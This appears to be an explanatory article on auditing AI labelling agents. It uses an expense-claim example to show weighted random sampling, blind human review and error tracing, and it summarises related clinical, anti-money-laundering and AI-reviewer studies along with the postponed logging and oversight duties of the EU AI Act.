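An employer could audit the agent's rejections by interviewing or hiring a small random share of the rejected applicants. Courts and hospitals can seldom run such experiments, but researchers can sometimes compare lenient and strict decision-makers who handle similar cases. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes another approach for patients whose treatment determined whether anyone could observe a recovery. It uses ordinary accuracy measures where the outcome is certain, and experts' estimates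 of what would have happened where it is not. Because those estimates are informed guesses, an audit should report the results for the two groups separately.

### Designing the audit

The expense company can measure both wrong flags and misses with a sample of 616 claims:

1. The auditors list all 10,000 claims by the agent's original label. They draw one in five of the flagged claims (270) and one in 25 of the unflagged claims (346) at random.
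2. Someone outside the review team shuffles the claims together and removes the agent's label, its reasoning and any sign of what happened next, such as an appeal letter.
3. Reviewers read the original receipts and notes, and apply the travel policy that was in force at the time. They make the same checks on every claim.
4. A second reviewer independently labels some of the claims, and a senior auditor settles disagreements.
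5. The analyst counts each flagged claim five times and each unflagged claim 25 times, then reports errors by group and by the action the company took.

The second step matters because labels influence reviewers. If reviewers saw the flags and upheld 90% of the wrong ones, the most extreme rate in the hiring experiment, the audit would show 97% precision instead of 67%.

The third step avoids a related bias. If auditors telephone the hotel about every flagged claim but only glance at the others, they will overlook claims that should have been flagged. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this differential verification, and warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

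If the sample matches the true rates, the results are as follows:

| | Reviewed | Ineligible | Eligible | Weight | Estimated ineligible | Estimated eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 270 | 180 | 90 | 5 | 900 | 450 |
| Unflagged | 346 | 4 | 342 | 25 | 100 | 8,550 |

The weighted counts reproduce the agent's confusion matrix, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Without the weights, an analyst would get a sensitivity of 98% (180/184) and a specificity of 79% (342/432). At €20 a claim, the review costs €12,320, compared with €200,000 for checking every claim.

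### How many misses a clean sample allows

The estimate of 100 misses comes from only four claims, so it is very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from about 27 to 254 misses, which puts sensitivity between 78% and 97%. The audit measures specificity much more precisely, to within about one percentage point.

Finding no misses at all would not prove that there were none. If 1% of the unflagged claims were ineligible, auditors who drew 300 of them would still have a 5% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). A clean sample of 300 therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 1%. Among 8,650 unflagged claims, that leaves room for about 86 misses:

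| Unflagged claims reviewed, all eligible | Misses still possible | Lowest sensitivity still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 255 | 78% |
| 300 | about 86 | 91% |
| 1,000 | about 26 | 97% |

The highest remaining rate is approximately 3 divided by the sample size. The last column assumes that the agent caught 900 ineligible claims.

### Errors by group and by action

Splitting the results by group shows that the agent's flags are less reliable for sales staff. The 270 flagged claims would include about 108 from office staff, 18 of them wrongly flagged, and 162 from sales staff, 72 of them wrongly flagged. Precision is then 83% for office staff and 56% for sales staff, each to within about seven percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The audit would find only about two misses in each group, which is too few to compare. A company that wanted to compare miss rates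 would have to review far more unflagged claims.

The same wrong label can also have different consequences. Suppose a clerk had released 60 of the 90 wrongly flagged claims in the sample and the company had refused the other 30. Weighting the sample then gives an estimate of about 300 valid claims paid late and 150 never paid. The confusion matrix counts both as false positives, but only the unpaid claims leave employees out of pocket. Comparing labels with actions also reveals software faults, such as a payment rule that ignores a clerk's correction.

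### Clinicians check a model judge

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) used a similar design to audit medical advice from AI systems. The researchers replayed 192 hospital admissions and 108 teaching cases, releasing the evidence in stages and asking each system at every stage what it would diagnose, test and treat. None of the advice reached a patient. They collected 1,289 trajectories, their term for one system's path through one case.

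A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged every decision. It rated potential harm from 0 to 3, and a rating of 2 or more made a decision "potentially unsafe". The researchers then grouped the trajectories by whether the judge had accepted the final diagnosis, found any earlier decision clinically unacceptable, or found any potentially unsafe. They drew 300 trajectories at random for human review, sampling groups in which the judge had found a bad decision at about twice the rate of the others. They also included trajectories that the judge had cleared, so they could correct for harm it had missed as well as for its false alarms.

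Three people from a pool of ten with clinical backgrounds independently scored each of the 1,372 decisions in the sample. They did not see the judge's ratings, the name of the system or any later evidence. The middle of their three scores became the gold label, except in cases that the researchers sent to a senior physician:

- the harm scores were two or more levels apart;
- one person called a decision acceptable and another called it unacceptable;
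- someone disputed a critical treatment, discharge or emergency action.

The first rule prevents the middle score from hiding a serious warning. If the scores are 0, 1 and 3, the middle score is 1, even though one reviewer thought the patient could die or suffer permanent injury. At least one of these conditions applied to 23% of decisions. The senior physicians also reviewed a random 10% of the remaining decisions, and disagreed with the reviewers about whether a decision was unacceptable or potentially unsafe in only 2% of those. The referral rule therefore seems to have caught most of the decisions that needed a second look.

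After weighting, the judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians. Even when the judge gave the highest harm rating, the clinicians chose a lower one 71% of the time. Without the human sample, the audit would have reported about twice as many potentially unsafe decisions.

After calibration, 55.2% of the trajectories from a Chinese hospital that ended in an acceptable diagnosis had passed through at least one potentially unsafe decision (95% interval 42.9% to 66.9%). The figure was 76.2% for admissions to an American hospital and 39.6% for the teaching cases. An audit that checked only final diagnoses would have missed all of these decisions.

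These percentages depend heavily on whose judgement is the standard. The clinicians agreed little about harm (alpha = 0.23), and the intervals account for which trajectories were chosen but not which clinicians. Everyone judging the decisions also knew the patient's final diagnosis. They were told to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time, but knowing the diagnosis can still make an earlier omission look more obvious than it was.

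### From 3,753 transactions to a million

Weights matter even more when positives are very rare. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small test of whether language models can detect money laundering. The full test set contains 1,015,669 simulated transactions, of which 1,251 are illicit. The researchers kept every illicit transaction and sampled 2,502 legitimate ones, which left 3,753 for the models to label.

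A program that flags everything has a precision of 33.3% on this small set and 0.123% on the full one. The researchers recover the second figure by giving each transaction a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection, a method Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952. The expense audit's weights of 5 and 25 follow the same rule.

Seven open-weight models had unweighted precision of 32% to 34%. After weighting, their precision was between 0.94 and 1.03 times that of the program that flags everything, so they barely distinguished illicit transactions from legitimate ones. This was partly because the prompts did not mark which transaction the model should judge, and 324 of the 3,753 prompts omitted that transaction.

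The researchers also kept all 363 legitimate transactions that conventional classifiers had rated most suspicious, because wrong flags were most likely among them. Each of the other 2,139 represents about 474 transactions on average, so one wrong flag among them adds hundreds to the estimated total of wrong flags, which is one reason the uncertainty remained large. When Nitarach and colleagues used the design to evaluate conventional classifiers, the F1 estimates were usually close to the true values, but their 95% intervals averaged 27 to 55 points wide.

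A company with live claims cannot include every ineligible claim in its sample, because it doesn't yet know which claims are ineligible. It can still sample likely errors more heavily, for example by drawing extra foreign receipts.

### Using another model as the auditor

Human review is slow. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from reviews of scientific papers, about nine and a half minutes each. A model could read all 8,650 unflagged claims in far less time.

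In the same study, GPT-5.2's criticisms met the scientists' combined standard for correctness, significance and evidence 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best-rated human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones that no human reviewer had raised. But pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of issues, compared with 3% for pairs of humans, so a second AI reviewer adds less new information than a second human does.

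In the expense pipeline, the value of a second model depends on whether it shares the agent's mistakes. Suppose it has the same sensitivity and specificity as the agent and rereads every unflagged claim:

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Missed claims it finds | 90 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Eligible claims it flags | about 428 | 0 |
| Cost of having a clerk check its flags | about €10,350 | €0 |

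This is an excellent way to find misses when the errors are independent, since the random sample of 346 contained only four. But if the errors are identical, the company would see no new flags and might conclude that the agent had missed nothing.

To tell these situations apart, people have to review some of the claims that both models passed. If the models' errors were independent, there would be about 8,130 such claims, and even if reviewers found no misses in a sample of 300, the full set could still contain about 81. The second model therefore does little to reduce the human checking needed to rule out shared mistakes.

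The clinical audit used a model more safely. The model sorted the cases, and people then sampled from every group. As in design-based supervised learning, a poor model used this way makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

### What to log

An audit can establish that a label is wrong, but the company needs a record of how the label came about in order to find the cause and undo the damage. For each claim, it should store:

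| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| The input exactly as the agent received it | Shows whether the agent had the relevant page or, as at the VA, only the start of the document |
| Model version, prompt and settings | Identifies other labels made in the same way |
| The label and the full original output | Separates a wrong answer from software that misread a right one |
| The rule that used the label, with its version | Lets the company work out what a correct label would have led to |
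| The action, its time and anyone who approved it | Identifies what to reverse and who was affected |

Each label also needs its own identifier, and every later step should store the identifiers of the labels it used. Without these records, the company might know that a quarterly total was wrong but not which labels went into it. When someone corrects a label, the system should add a new entry and keep the old one, because the old label explains the action the pipeline took.

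Records that the company can quietly edit are weak evidence in a dispute. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, argues that an outsider must be able to trust a record without trusting the company. One way to do this is to deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's log with a third party, so that later changes can be detected.

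### Finding every affected decision

Suppose the auditors find that the agent flagged a valid hotel bill because it read Swedish kronor as euros. They should trace that label forwards to everything that depended on it, including the held payment, the notice to the employee, any mark on the employee's record and the year's total of ineligible claims.

Auditors also need to look for other claims with the same fault. They can use the log to select every foreign-currency claim that the agent labelled with the same model and prompt. The search has to include unflagged claims, because an expensive hotel bill in pounds would look cheaper if the agent read the amount as euros.

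A clerk then relabels the selected claims, and the company runs the saved version of the payment rule on the corrected labels. If the rule now leads to a different action, the company has to reverse its decision; otherwise it only has to correct the record. If nobody can identify the cause, the company has to search more widely, perhaps checking every claim since the last change of model.

Correcting a wrong label doesn't undo all of its effects. The company can still pay a refused claim, but by then the employee may have paid credit card interest. If a small classifier was trained on the wrong label, deleting that label from the training data doesn't change the classifier until someone retrains it.

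A correction in the middle of a chain can also cause new problems. Chen, Jiang and colleagues took 150 errors by their clinical systems and continued each case with different kinds of feedback:

| Feedback after the error | Error gone at the next stage | New potentially unsafe problem within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| "Reject and reconsider" | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Explanation of the error and the right action | 73.6% | 30.2% |

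Telling the system it was wrong without explaining why had almost no effect. Adding an explanation removed most errors, but new problems followed more often, and some involved claims that the latest evidence did not support. The researchers suspect that systems kept relying on a correction after the patient's situation had changed. Someone who corrects a label in a running pipeline should therefore also review the next few decisions.

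### Which legal duties apply now

In the EU, the most detailed duties to log and oversee such systems do not apply yet. The AI Act imposes them on "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. An expense agent is less clearly high-risk, though it is more likely to qualify if the company uses its flags to evaluate or discipline employees.

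These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. These systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

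| Duty in the EU | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| High-risk systems record events automatically (AI Act, Article 12) | Postponed |
| Providers and users of high-risk systems keep those logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Postponed |
| High-risk systems reach an appropriate level of accuracy, stated in their instructions (Article 15) | Postponed |
| Competent people oversee high-risk systems, and users monitor how they work (Articles 14 and 26) | Postponed |
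| Organisations keep personal data accurate and correct errors on request (data protection regulation, Articles 5 and 16) | Applies |
| Organisations may make purely automated decisions with serious effects only in limited circumstances (data protection regulation, Article 22) | Applies |

The SCHUFA ruling therefore already binds a company whose software effectively decides who gets a loan or a job. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This may help auditors who need sensitive information, such as ethnicity, to compare error rates across groups.

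The postponed rules will leave much of the audit's design to the company even after they take effect. Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide notes that the Act does not specify which data to record. A company could keep complete logs without ever reviewing an unflagged case.

Meeting the oversight duty also takes more than naming someone to do it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written before the delay, recommends documenting who reviews the system's output, what authority they have, what prompts them to intervene and what they did when something went wrong.

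The six-month minimum for logs may be too short for an annual audit. If the expense company reviews each year's claims the following January and keeps logs for only six months, it will have lost the records for the first half of the year. It needs to keep the logs longer, within the limits data protection law sets on storing personal information.
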